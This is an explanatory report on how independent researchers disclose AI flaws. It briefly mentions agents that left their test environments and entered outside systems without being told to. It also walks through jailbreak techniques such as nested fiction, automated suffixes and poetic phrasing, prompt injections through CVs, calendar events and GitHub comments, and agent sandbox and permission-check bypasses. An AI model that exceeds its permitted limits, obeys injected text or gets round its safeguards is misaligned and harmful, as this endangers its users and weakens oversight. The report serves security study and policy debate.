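# Publishing AI vulnerabilities without the vendor: independent researchers, disclosure norms, incentives and risks

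## Background: AI vulnerabilities and the disclosure rules inherited from software security

Vulnerability disclosure means telling a product's maker, an intermediary or the public about a security flaw. In AI, most of these flaws are ways to make a model such as ChatGPT or Claude do something its maker meant to prevent. People outside the companies find many of them, and there is no settled norm for what they should do next.

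Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT, says in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that some people who find flaws in AI models stay silent because they fear being banned from the service or prosecuted for breaking its terms of use. Finders can also report a flaw to the company, sometimes through a bug bounty (a programme in which a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws under its rules). But the same trick may work on several companies' models, and Longpre complains that some finders tell only one of them. Finders can instead go to a coordinator, a third party such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes the report to every affected vendor.

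Researchers can publish some or all of the details of a vulnerability. In July 2025 Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, began naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting each flaw, while withholding the technical details. Willis (2025) called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Other researchers post the whole method, often on the social network X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, warn that bad actors could use a powerful method posted this way to extract dangerous information before the company fixes the vulnerability.

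The finder can also sell the flaw. Ordinary software flaws have lawful buyers, such as Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for them and then reports them to the vendors. According to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022), the program had taken more than 10,000 flaws from discovery to patch since 2005. For methods of attacking AI models, the worry is that finders will sell them on the black market. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has named this as a risk where no legitimate, well-paid channel exists.

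### The flaws, and one of the defences

*Flaw* is the broadest term in use. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy, explicit or implicit, on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. The paper reserves *incident* for a real event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. For example, a method that a researcher has recorded but nobody has used is a flaw, and a fraudster who uses it on a victim causes an incident.

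A **jailbreak** is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. In a harmless hypothetical example, a company trains its chatbot never to write insults, and a user gets a page of them by asking for a quarrel between two pirates in a stage play. A *universal* jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of blocked requests.

**Prompt injection** hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system then follows them against its user's interest. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model has no built-in boundary between the recruiter's instructions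 and the candidate's text. It receives both as one sequence and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it.

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, complained in 2024. By his definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, an attack is prompt injection only if an application joins its developer's trusted prompt to someone else's untrusted text. According to SC Media, the security group OWASP applies the term to any user prompt that alters a model's behaviour in unintended ways, which includes jailbreaks. Willison's narrower definition is more useful for disclosure because it separates attacks that put different people at risk. A chatbot's user carries out a jailbreak, whereas in the CV example the user is the recruiter whom the attack deceives.

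A **sandbox exploit** makes an AI system act outside the restricted environment or permissions it was given. These exploits mostly involve agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. For example, a researcher might get an agent that is only allowed to edit one project folder to leave an empty text file on the desktop. More serious exploits include escapes from virtual machines and containers, which are software enclosures that isolate a program from the rest of a computer. Anthropic lists such escapes among the activities it wants its Claude Fable 5 model to refuse for now, but notes that security professionals do this kind of work every day.

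Some refusals come from a **safety classifier**, a separate AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of a classifier that should allow a student's college chemistry homework but block a request for help making chemical weapons. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests in order to catch more dangerous ones, so a programmer who asks for help with debugging may occasionally be blocked by mistake. Someone who gets around a classifier has therefore not necessarily obtained anything dangerous.

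### Who counts as an independent researcher

In this report, an independent researcher is someone who neither works for the AI company nor is under contract with it for the finding in question. A researcher whose contract with the company covers only other work therefore still counts as independent.

A hobbyist who posts jailbreaks under a pseudonym meets the definition, which requires neither credentials nor a real name. But anonymity limits the choice of reporting channels, since only three of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accepted anonymous reports.

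University groups also count as independent, unless the company has hired them to do the testing. The same organisation can do both independent and contracted work. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave leads, tests models for many developers before release. Flaws it finds under those agreements don't count as independent findings, though any it finds on its own initiative in a model already on the market do.

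A security firm may publish flaws to win customers. In 2001 Marc Maiffret of the security company eEye defended full disclosure, the practice of publishing all details of a flaw at once, and claimed in osOpinion's *Full Disclosure* that most security experts agreed with him. eEye had a commercial interest in being known for its discoveries. Such an interest is a reason to discount a firm's own account of how serious its discoveries are, but it doesn't make the firm dependent on the vendor whose product it criticises.

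Research teams at software companies already routinely report vulnerabilities in rivals' products. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a running list of the team's reports, showed 44 open reports on 3 November 2026, 33 of them on Apple products. Under the definition, Google's staff are independent of Apple even though the companies compete. They are not independent of Google, but the list shows little sign of favouritism, since five of the six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix concerned Google's own Android and Pixel.

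AI companies now also find and report flaws in other people's software. OpenAI announced in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it would report the flaws its systems find and leave the timing of disclosure open-ended by default. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will instead give vendors 30 days to fix serious bugs and 45 days to fix others before it publishes them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. The new deadlines generally do not cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

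A contractor under an NDA, a non-disclosure agreement that forbids the researcher to reveal the finding, is not independent for that finding. The same goes for an outsider who joins a bounty programme on similar terms. Both OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose even resolved findings without its express consent, and that OpenAI's NDA covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Participants in Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks still count as independent, because they sign no NDA and agree only to coordinate the timing of publication. Accepting a chatbot's terms of use doesn't make a researcher less independent either, since every user accepts them and they are not a contract to look for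 flaws.

### How software security reached its norms

In the early years, people who found security holes traded them in secret, according to practitioners' recollections in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, spread across the Internet. Palella's *Vulnerability Disclosure, The Double Edged Sword* recounts that CERT/CC began work that year in response. Its job was to collect reports, coordinate fixes among the affected vendors and then publish advisories.

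Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993, let researchers publish vulnerabilities directly, and it became the main venue for full disclosure. Google's security staff later described this philosophy as giving the details to everybody simultaneously, with no preferential treatment for any party, in a post excerpted in Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*. Its defenders held that administrators can't protect themselves against a vulnerability they don't know about, and that a vendor will hurry to fix it only if customers know about it too. The drawback is that full disclosure also gives the details to attackers, who read the same list.

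In October 2000, CERT/CC moved part of the way towards Bugtraq's position. Shawn Hernan, who led its vulnerability handling team, told the list's readers that CERT/CC would from then on publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) promised credit to the reporter and allowed earlier or later publication in special cases, such as when attackers were already exploiting the flaw. CERT/CC said it didn't keep unfixed flaws quiet because others routinely disclosed them anyway, often with working exploits, before vendors had had a fair chance to respond.

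Others wanted less publication, or none. The movement behind the site Anti.security.is campaigned against revealing any flaw that was not yet public, so that "script kiddies", attackers without the skill to write their own tools, would have nothing to copy. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* places the movement around the time of the Nimda worm of 2001. That same year, Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, attacked full disclosure in an essay titled *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. The alternative, telling the vendor privately and waiting to publish, became known as "responsible disclosure".

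Many researchers rejected the term "responsible disclosure" because it makes anyone who publishes without the vendor's approval irresponsible by definition, while a vendor that does nothing about a report for a year gets no such label. The term also came with an accusation about motive, as when *It's Time to be Responsible*, a guest article in SecurityFocus, charged that many full disclosers cared more about the esteem of being first than about the consequences. Microsoft later asked people to replace the term with "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", which now means telling the vendor first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline.

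International standards set out procedures for the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how a vendor receives reports and issues advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers how its staff check a report, judge its urgency and produce a remedy between those two steps. Neither prescribes a number of days, so the standards did not settle the dispute between Bugtraq contributors and vendors over timing.

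Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a vulnerability, then publishes the details even if the flaw is still open. According to its policy FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019), Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timing for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, the team had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them without a patch, so vendors met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. One vendor responded 40% faster than before.

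These are Project Zero's own figures, with no comparison group. Some of the speed may have come from delaying fixes for bugs other people reported, since Project Zero concedes that some vendors prioritize its bugs over those without a deadline. Still, the contrast with the preceding decade is large and hard to explain if the threat of publication had no effect.

The FAQ answers the concern that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. It argues that a typical report describes only one flaw in the chain an attack needs, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could usually have managed without the report. This argument assumes that attacks are difficult to build, which Project Zero no longer thinks is true. The team announced a stricter rule in November 2026, and Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the reasons.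 Language models help attackers find bugs, and they turn a published patch into a working attack so quickly that the team now treats the time between the two as zero. Project Zero was also finding several bugs a week in products where it once found a few a year, which was too many to negotiate over one by one.

Project Zero has ended the extra 30 days that vendors had been given since 2021 to get a finished patch onto users' machines. Its disclosure deadline will also fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* reports that vendors consulted by Project Zero objected that an abrupt change could expose unfixed bugs and that some vendors might stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins says that software maintainers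 will burn out and give up. Easier attacks make publishing an unfixed flaw more dangerous than it was in 2019, but they also make secrecy less useful, because more attackers will find the flaw unaided. Project Zero is shortening its deadline on the assumption that the second effect is larger.

### The bargain and what it assumes

All these deadlines rest on the same bargain. The researcher keeps the flaw secret for a limited period, called the embargo. In return, the vendor fixes it, the researcher gets credit, and the public eventually learns what was wrong. The researcher's power to publish anyway holds the vendor to its side. If a vendor declines to fix a bug that Project Zero has reported, for example, the team makes its report public. An NDA with no end date takes away that power while still binding the researcher to secrecy.

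Withholding details of a flaw makes sense only if the vendor can fix it. In ordinary software, the vendor can usually change some lines of code, test the change and ship it, and the embargo can then end. Some flaws take longer to fix. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in the design of computer processors, and it still allows extra time for hardware. Other flaws remain after the vendor releases a patch. The Zero Day Initiative was buying the same bugs more than once after vendors had supposedly repaired them, and in 2022 it shortened its usual 120-day deadline to between 30 and 90 days for flaws that a patch had failed to fix.

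The bargain also depends on one vendor being responsible for the flaw, so that the researcher knows whom to tell and that vendor's fix protects everyone. This already does not always hold for modern software. As Willis pointed out in 2025, when a phone chip maker repairs its driver, users stay exposed until their phone's manufacturer includes the repair in its own update. Coordinators exist for such cases, but each additional party told about a flaw could leak it. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, citing leaks and slower patching as reasons.

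Lastly, an embargo makes sense only if few others are about to find the same flaw. If only the vendor and the reporter know about it, 90 days of silence do users almost no harm, but if an attacker finds it in the first week, the embargo mainly keeps the victims from learning of the danger. Finding a flaw that someone else has already found is called rediscovery, and practitioners in ordinary software are now much less confident that it is rare. The security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop in April 2026 and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Soon afterwards, another researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors, and third parties who had independently found the same class of flaw broke it within hours.

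These cases are striking, but they don't measure how often bugs are rediscovered, and Project Zero admits that it can't know for sure when an attacker has found a bug first. Even so, the people who run embargoes are changing their behaviour because of them. Anthropic gave rediscovery as a reason for its 30-day deadline. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley to an open-source security mailing list, in which he said he was "sorely tempted" to treat any bug found with a language model as trivially discoverable by others, and to stop pretending that an embargo had any point.

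## Jailbreaks released in public and how the companies responded

A researcher who publicizes a jailbreak has to decide how much of it to show. The least revealing option is to claim only that it works, usually with screenshots of answers the model should have refused to give. Some researchers describe the method but leave out details others would need to repeat it. Others publish the full prompt, which anyone can paste into a chatbot. A few keep public collections of jailbreaks and add to them as new models come out.

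Whether a researcher publishes the full prompt or only screenshots determines who can check the claim. Anyone can try a full prompt, including the company's engineers and someone who wants the dangerous answer. Screenshots give an attacker almost nothing to copy, but readers then have to rely on what the researcher and the company say.

### Pliny the Liberator's collections and the jailbreak he withheld

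The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posts jailbreaks of new models around the time companies launch them. He also keeps public collections of prompts. The best known, L1B3RT4S, is on GitHub and sorts the prompts by the company whose models they target.

Such a collection of jailbreaks can stay useful after the models it was written for are gone. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on the Chinese company's DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill got past the model's safeguards 98 to 100% of the time in every dangerous field the team tested.

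The security company 0DIN makes a similar claim about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, reporting that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked within hours of the model's release. 0DIN sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits from a high count, and outsiders can't check the number without the prompts. The FAR.AI result makes the claim easier to believe, though.

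A public collection also gives AI companies a free set of tests. DeepSeek could have run the old jailbreak on its new model before launch, and either it didn't or it launched anyway. Companies can't do this with jailbreaks that their finders keep private, as some do, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*. Academics also maintain public collections for testing. The university lecture slides *Jailbreaking Presentation* direct students to one of them, JailbreakBench.

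Pliny's claims about Fable 5 in June 2026 show how little readers can verify from sample outputs. According to Eduard Kovacs of SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined his examples and said that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already in public sources. Readers can't tell from a screenshot which model wrote a text. Anthropic searched its usage records and reported no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content out of the model, but nobody outside the company can repeat that search.

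On 24 July 2026, Pliny withheld what he called a universal jailbreak, saying he feared "more model bans". A month earlier, Fable 5 had come under an export control after other researchers reported a jailbreak. The security specialist Kate Moussouris, quoted by Willison, says that jailbreak amounted to asking the model to "fix this code".

Pliny said the worry was that the authorities would take a model away from everyone who uses it, not that attackers would copy the method. This is a reason to withhold the prompt only if officials wait for proof before they act. If the news that a universal jailbreak exists is enough to alarm them, announcing one is risky even if the prompt is withheld.

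Withholding the prompt also prevents readers from checking how many kinds of blocked request the jailbreak covers, so they cannot test Pliny's claim that it is "universal." Project Zero also omits the details from its early notices, but by then it has already sent the vendor a full report. If a researcher announces a jailbreak without reporting it to the company, the company has to guess which safeguard failed.

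### Complete methods from university researchers

University researchers were publishing complete jailbreak methods by the summer of 2023. OpenAI had already asked outside testers to look for ways to misuse its latest model. The testers got it to suggest how to buy illegal firearms online, among other things, and OpenAI added guardrails in response. But in July, The New York Times (2023) reported that people had been showing for months that they could get around the guardrails.

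The same month, Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues released a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. It searches for strings of characters that make a model comply when a user adds them to a request. The team ran the search on models whose inner workings they could inspect, and some of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. They told the companies before publishing, as a software researcher would.

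However, the companies had no single flaw to repair, because the program could produce new strings even if a company blocked every one in the paper. Advance notice gave the companies time to prepare for the publicity and block the published examples, but the method would still have worked after an embargo of any plausible length.

Matt Fredrikson, one of Zou's co-authors, now also runs Gray Swan AI, a company that helps others secure AI systems. He told The Spokesman-Review in 2026 that guardrails "remain a challenge and likely will for some time". His company sells a remedy for this problem, but the article also cites independent evidence from researchers in Italy, who got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by phrasing requests in poetic language.

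The poetry result shows a limit to publishing a method with the details removed. If a method depends on a precise string of characters, a researcher can describe the idea and keep the string secret. But the poetry method is mostly the idea itself, so a journalist can hardly report the finding without telling readers roughly what to try. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, says poetry is only one of many changes of style that work.

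### Kuszmar's "Inception" and CERT/CC

Dave Kuszmar reported a jailbreak he called "Inception" to CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure. The jailbreak uses one fictional scenario to set up another in which the model acts as if it had no safeguards. Jacob Liddle reported a second technique. On 25 April 2025 CERT/CC published both in note VU#667211, which describes them in general terms and includes no prompts.

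The Inception jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on chatbots from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) shows that some companies had less warning than others. CERT/CC notified five of them on 6 March, 50 days before publication. Meta was notified on 18 March, and X, which the note lists as the vendor of the chatbot Grok, on 8 April, only 17 days before publication.

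How the companies used that time is hard to establish. According to the note, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to stop the jailbreaks. But its list of seven vendors includes a statement from only one, DeepSeek. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and X are listed with no statement received and their status unknown. Microsoft isn't on the list, although the note names its Copilot as affected. Some vendors may have told CERT/CC about changes informally, but users couldn't tell from the note whether their particular chatbot was now safer.

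The example DeepSeek received seemed to expose its model's internal settings and hidden instructions. DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked, and that it regarded Kuszmar's finding as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The list therefore marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, but the description above it includes DeepSeek among the affected services.

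DeepSeek may well have been right that nothing leaked, but it conceded that the method got around the model's restrictions, which is what Kuszmar's report was about. The words "Not Affected" would therefore mislead anyone who read nothing else. DeepSeek also promised to keep improving its protections, but fourteen months later Struppek and colleagues found that an old public jailbreak worked unchanged on its newest model. This suggests that the general promise had achieved little, though the jailbreak was not necessarily Inception, so the finding doesn't show that DeepSeek ignored Kuszmar's report.

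CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, but said the risk was higher because they worked on so many systems. A company that fully fixed Inception would still have had other attacks to deal with. In its coverage of the note, The Hacker News listed three more from the preceding months. Two were other ways of prompting a model past its safeguards, and the third corrupted an AI agent's stored memory.

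*How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), a first-person account published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum on 14 July 2026, describes several techniques that worked on nearly all major language models. Kuszmar called for companies to deploy the models more slowly and be more open about them, and for large-scale safety research before society comes to depend on them further. By then he was using his findings as evidence in an argument about the whole industry, and no longer treated them as separate bugs for individual vendors to fix.

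In December 2026 Kuszmar returned to a single bug, Inception, in a complaint that the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Two of the seven jailbreaks he had described in July had worked on Claude. Kuszmar says he reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". He tried Inception again a few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, and he says exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. He also says Anthropic has not answered his reports.

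This is only his account, but it is more specific than most claims in this field, and Anthropic could test it in minutes by running the original prompts. If they still work, Anthropic may have closed the report without changing anything, or it may have fixed the model in use at the time and then released a newer one without the fix. It may also have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. One successful retest can't show which of these happened, but "resolved" would be a misleading label in any of these cases.

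Kuszmar also connects the unanswered reports with incidents in which Claude agents entered outside computer systems. This part of his complaint is weaker, because an agent can enter someone else's system without any user trying to jailbreak it. Slow replies to jailbreak reports may suggest that a company is careless in general, but they don't explain why an agent went beyond its limits.

### Mindgard and Moonshot's Kimi models

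In July 2026 Mindgard, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, jailbroke two models from Moonshot AI of Beijing, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. Mindgard told Moonshot before publishing but did not wait for its agreement. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that a jailbroken Kimi would then produce ideas on other harmful subjects unprompted.

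Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later, according to the news site bdnews24.com in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Mindgard published its findings in a blog post on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. It says Moonshot got in touch only after the BBC asked the company for comment that month.

Garraghan says the post left out the essential details of the jailbreak, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații*. This makes the jailbreak harder to copy, but outsiders have to rely on Mindgard, a firm that sells AI security testing. Mindgard also did not establish whether Kimi's advice on weapons or assassinations would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. The finding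 is therefore good evidence that the safeguards failed but weak evidence that Kimi gave anyone a dangerous ability.

Moonshot told the BBC that it welcomed outside scrutiny, was reviewing the matter internally and was talking with Mindgard. It also told Mindgard by email that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in its own tests.

That figure doesn't address Mindgard's finding, because a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still comply when jailbroken. FAR.AI measured this gap in a later Kimi model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when the same short piece of text accompanied each request.

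The FAR.AI researchers published on 9 November, about six weeks after the press reported on Moonshot's review. They tested a different model, so their results don't show whether Mindgard's method still works. But they do show that a Moonshot model was still vulnerable to a simple attack at that point.

Kimi is also an open-weight model, so people can download it and run it on their own computers. Moonshot can change the version it hosts but not the copies others have already downloaded, and an embargo would have made no difference to those copies. The danger is limited because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the model), and few individuals own hardware that can run it. A criminal group or a government could rent or buy that hardware.

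One of the problems Mindgard described looks more like an ordinary software flaw. Mindgard believes hackers could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run programs on the model's computing infrastructure and connect from there to the internet, giving them a base for cyberattacks. If so, Moonshot could limit the damage on its own service by restricting what the model's tools can reach, even without stopping the jailbreak. Telling Moonshot before publishing therefore makes much more sense for this problem than for the model's dangerous answers.

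### What the companies' responses meant for the researchers

The most common public response was silence. A company that hosts its own model can change it overnight without telling anyone, so a researcher who gets no answer can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or never read the email. The only way to find out is to try the jailbreak again, which means asking the model for things the company forbids. Kuszmar did this, but a researcher who feared losing their account might not.

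A claimed fix needs the same kind of retest, with more than the original prompt. The lecture slides in *Jailbreaking Presentation* quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. A company that blocks the wording it received can truthfully report that the submitted example no longer works, but someone who rephrases the request may still get through. If the company closes the report after blocking that wording, the researcher has to open a new one for the same weakness.

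The companies that responded publicly mostly disputed how significant the findings were. Moonshot cited how often its models refuse, DeepSeek cited the type of flaw, and Anthropic, in the Fable 5 case, argued that the answers were harmless. Anthropic's argument is the most relevant of the three, because the danger of a jailbreak depends on what someone can do with the answers. It is also the hardest for outsiders to assess, because publishing the answers might itself do harm.

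A company can also invite the finder into a bug bounty. Anthropic has run one for jailbreaks of its safeguards, but no such invitation to Kuszmar, Pliny or Mindgard appears in the accounts of these cases. An invitation could have got them an answer and perhaps some money, but confidentiality terms like those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons-related bounties could also have stopped them from publishing what they found under the programme.

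## Sandbox and agent exploits released in public

Mindgard's warning that hackers could run programs through a jailbroken Kimi is one of several findings about AI agents. An agent can open files, run commands and send data, so an attacker who controls one can do damage without making the model write anything dangerous.

Unlike jailbreaks, these exploits usually harm the user, such as the recruiter in the CV example. An attacker may steal the user's files or passwords, or take control of their computer.

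Researchers can also demonstrate the harm safely. If they can make an agent open the Calculator app on a test machine, they could have made it run a program that steals files. Jailbreakers have no such harmless substitute, because an answer that proves a model will help build a weapon is itself dangerous.

The vendor can often fix a sandbox or agent flaw with a code change, as in ordinary software. Prompt injection is the main exception, because it exploits how language models process text, but the vendor can still limit what a compromised agent can do.

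In summer 2026, some AI agents left their test environments on their own. These incidents differ from the exploits in this section because no attacker was directing the agents. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* describes some of the incidents.

### How the exploits work

A coding agent runs the commands it writes, so its maker often encloses it in a container or virtual machine. Some exploits escape it. The security company Armadin found one in the Windows version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office workers. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes two weaknesses. One let an attacker run commands as root, the account with full control of a system, and move from the inner sandbox into the virtual machine around it. The other removed the limits on which internet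 addresses the agent's commands could contact, so an attacker could send stolen data out.

Other exploits get data out of the sandbox without breaking out of it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends its outgoing traffic through a filter that should allow only approved addresses. The researcher Aonan Guan found that the filter and the operating system could interpret the same address differently, so the filter would approve one site while the computer connected to another, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* explains.

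An attacker can also get past the agent's permission checks. Many agents ask the user before they do something risky, or refuse to run commands that the user has forbidden. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped blocking forbidden commands when it received a long enough series of commands. Adversa blames a change that Anthropic made to improve performance.

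Asking users for permission is a weak safeguard even when it works as intended. Anthropic found in its usage data that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and it says users pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows. Anthropic has since built a mode for Claude Code that approves safer actions automatically, and it puts most of its engineering effort into containment.

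Prompt injection doesn't require a flaw in the sandbox or the permission step, because the agent carries out the attacker's instructions with access the user has already given it. Roy Paz describes an attack through Google Calendar in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. When a user asks Claude to look at recent events and deal with them, Claude follows instructions in one of the events to run a program. Paz's company, LayerX, reported the problem to Anthropic, which decided not to fix it at the time.

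One injection method may also work on several companies' agents. Guan and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University hijacked agents by putting instructions in comments and titles on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* says the method, which Guan named "Comment and Control", worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The hijacked agents could leak the keys and access tokens that programs use to log in to other services.

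Some of these attacks affect people who are trying to be careful. In 2026 the AI Now Institute built an exploit against Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex command-line tool that works when a user asks the agent to check someone else's code for security problems. Instructions injected into that code let the attacker run programs on the user's machine. The exploit worked on both tools, with several different models.

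Some exploits are hard to classify. In August 2026, Willison (2026) discussed an attack on Claude Code's automatic approval mode, then accepted a reader's objection that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed instructions from the malicious website. The attack worked because of the environment the agent was running in.

Attackers can also combine exploits. Guan pointed out that his filter bypass would have been most useful together with the Comment and Control injection, which would take over the agent so that the bypass could send the data out. A vendor that judges each report separately may therefore underestimate how serious they are together.

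### The Claude Dispatch flaw

Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, an agent on their computer. Gal Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, which the company Forever Security published on 4 November 2026, showed that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on the Claude website. A browser extension that could control the website could therefore give the agent orders in the user's name.

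In Weizman's test, the extension prompted Claude to install a software package. Claude did not install the unfamiliar package immediately, but did so after a reassuring message that seemed to come from the user. The approval questions gave no protection because the extension controlled the web page where they appeared and could answer them as well. The package then opened Calculator.

The attack works only if the victim has a malicious or compromised extension, is signed in to both the website and the desktop app, and has Dispatch turned on. Such an extension can already read sensitive pages and act through the user's accounts, so the flaw extends an existing compromise from the browser to the whole computer.

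Weizman says the extension could also reach a second computer on the same Claude account, such as a work laptop, but he did not demonstrate this. Forever Security sells protection for office computers, which gives it a reason to stress that scenario, but it says it has seen personal Claude accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at its customers' workplaces.

Jessica Lyons reported in The Register's *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw* that Anthropic had known about the flaw since May and had done nothing to fix it. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) gives a fuller timeline, based largely on the researchers' account. The researchers reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid on 19 May, but closed the report as a duplicate of an issue it had already found itself. On 13 October it told the researchers that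 it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of the month.

By 6 November that target had passed. Dispatch was closed to new users, but according to its help page, some existing users could "keep using it for now", and the page did not mention a retirement. So Lyons was right that the hole was still open. The label "won't fix" is less fair, because retiring the feature would remove this route of attack, if slowly.

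The researchers waited 174 days before publishing, almost twice Project Zero's 90-day deadline. If the report was a duplicate, Anthropic had known about the flaw for even longer. Waiting much longer would have been hard to justify, since users could protect themselves once they knew about the flaw. The researchers advised them to turn off cross-device Dispatch if they didn't need it and to check what their browser extensions were allowed to do. Publication let users take these steps before Anthropic had removed the feature.

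### Rehberger's Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, put public pressure on many vendors at once by publishing almost daily reports of flaws in AI agents, mostly coding tools, throughout August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, GitHub, Amazon and smaller companies. He first thought of such a series more than two years earlier, when ChatGPT gained plugins.

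In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), Rehberger says that he found vulnerabilities in every coding agent he reviewed and reported them to their vendors. Many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. Some of the flaws were still unfixed when the series began.

*The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the site for Embrace The Red's series, says the series also aimed to expose unresponsive vendors "to encourage accountability and timely action". Publishing everything in one month made it easy to compare those vendors with the ones that had fixed similar flaws, but it also showed attackers which products were still vulnerable.

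The same kinds of flaws recurred across products. Posts on Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Amp Code each described instructions hidden in invisible text, and many posts described ways to make an agent leak data. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called the series "fantastic and horrifying" and noted that people had been discussing prompt injection for almost three years. The repetition is better evidence of an industry-wide problem than any single exploit, although one researcher chose all the targets.

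The effect of the pressure is harder to judge. Two posts mention fixes in Amp Code in their titles, and flaws in GitHub Copilot and Claude Code received CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for software flaws. But Rehberger had first reported the flaws privately, so not every fix can be credited to publication.

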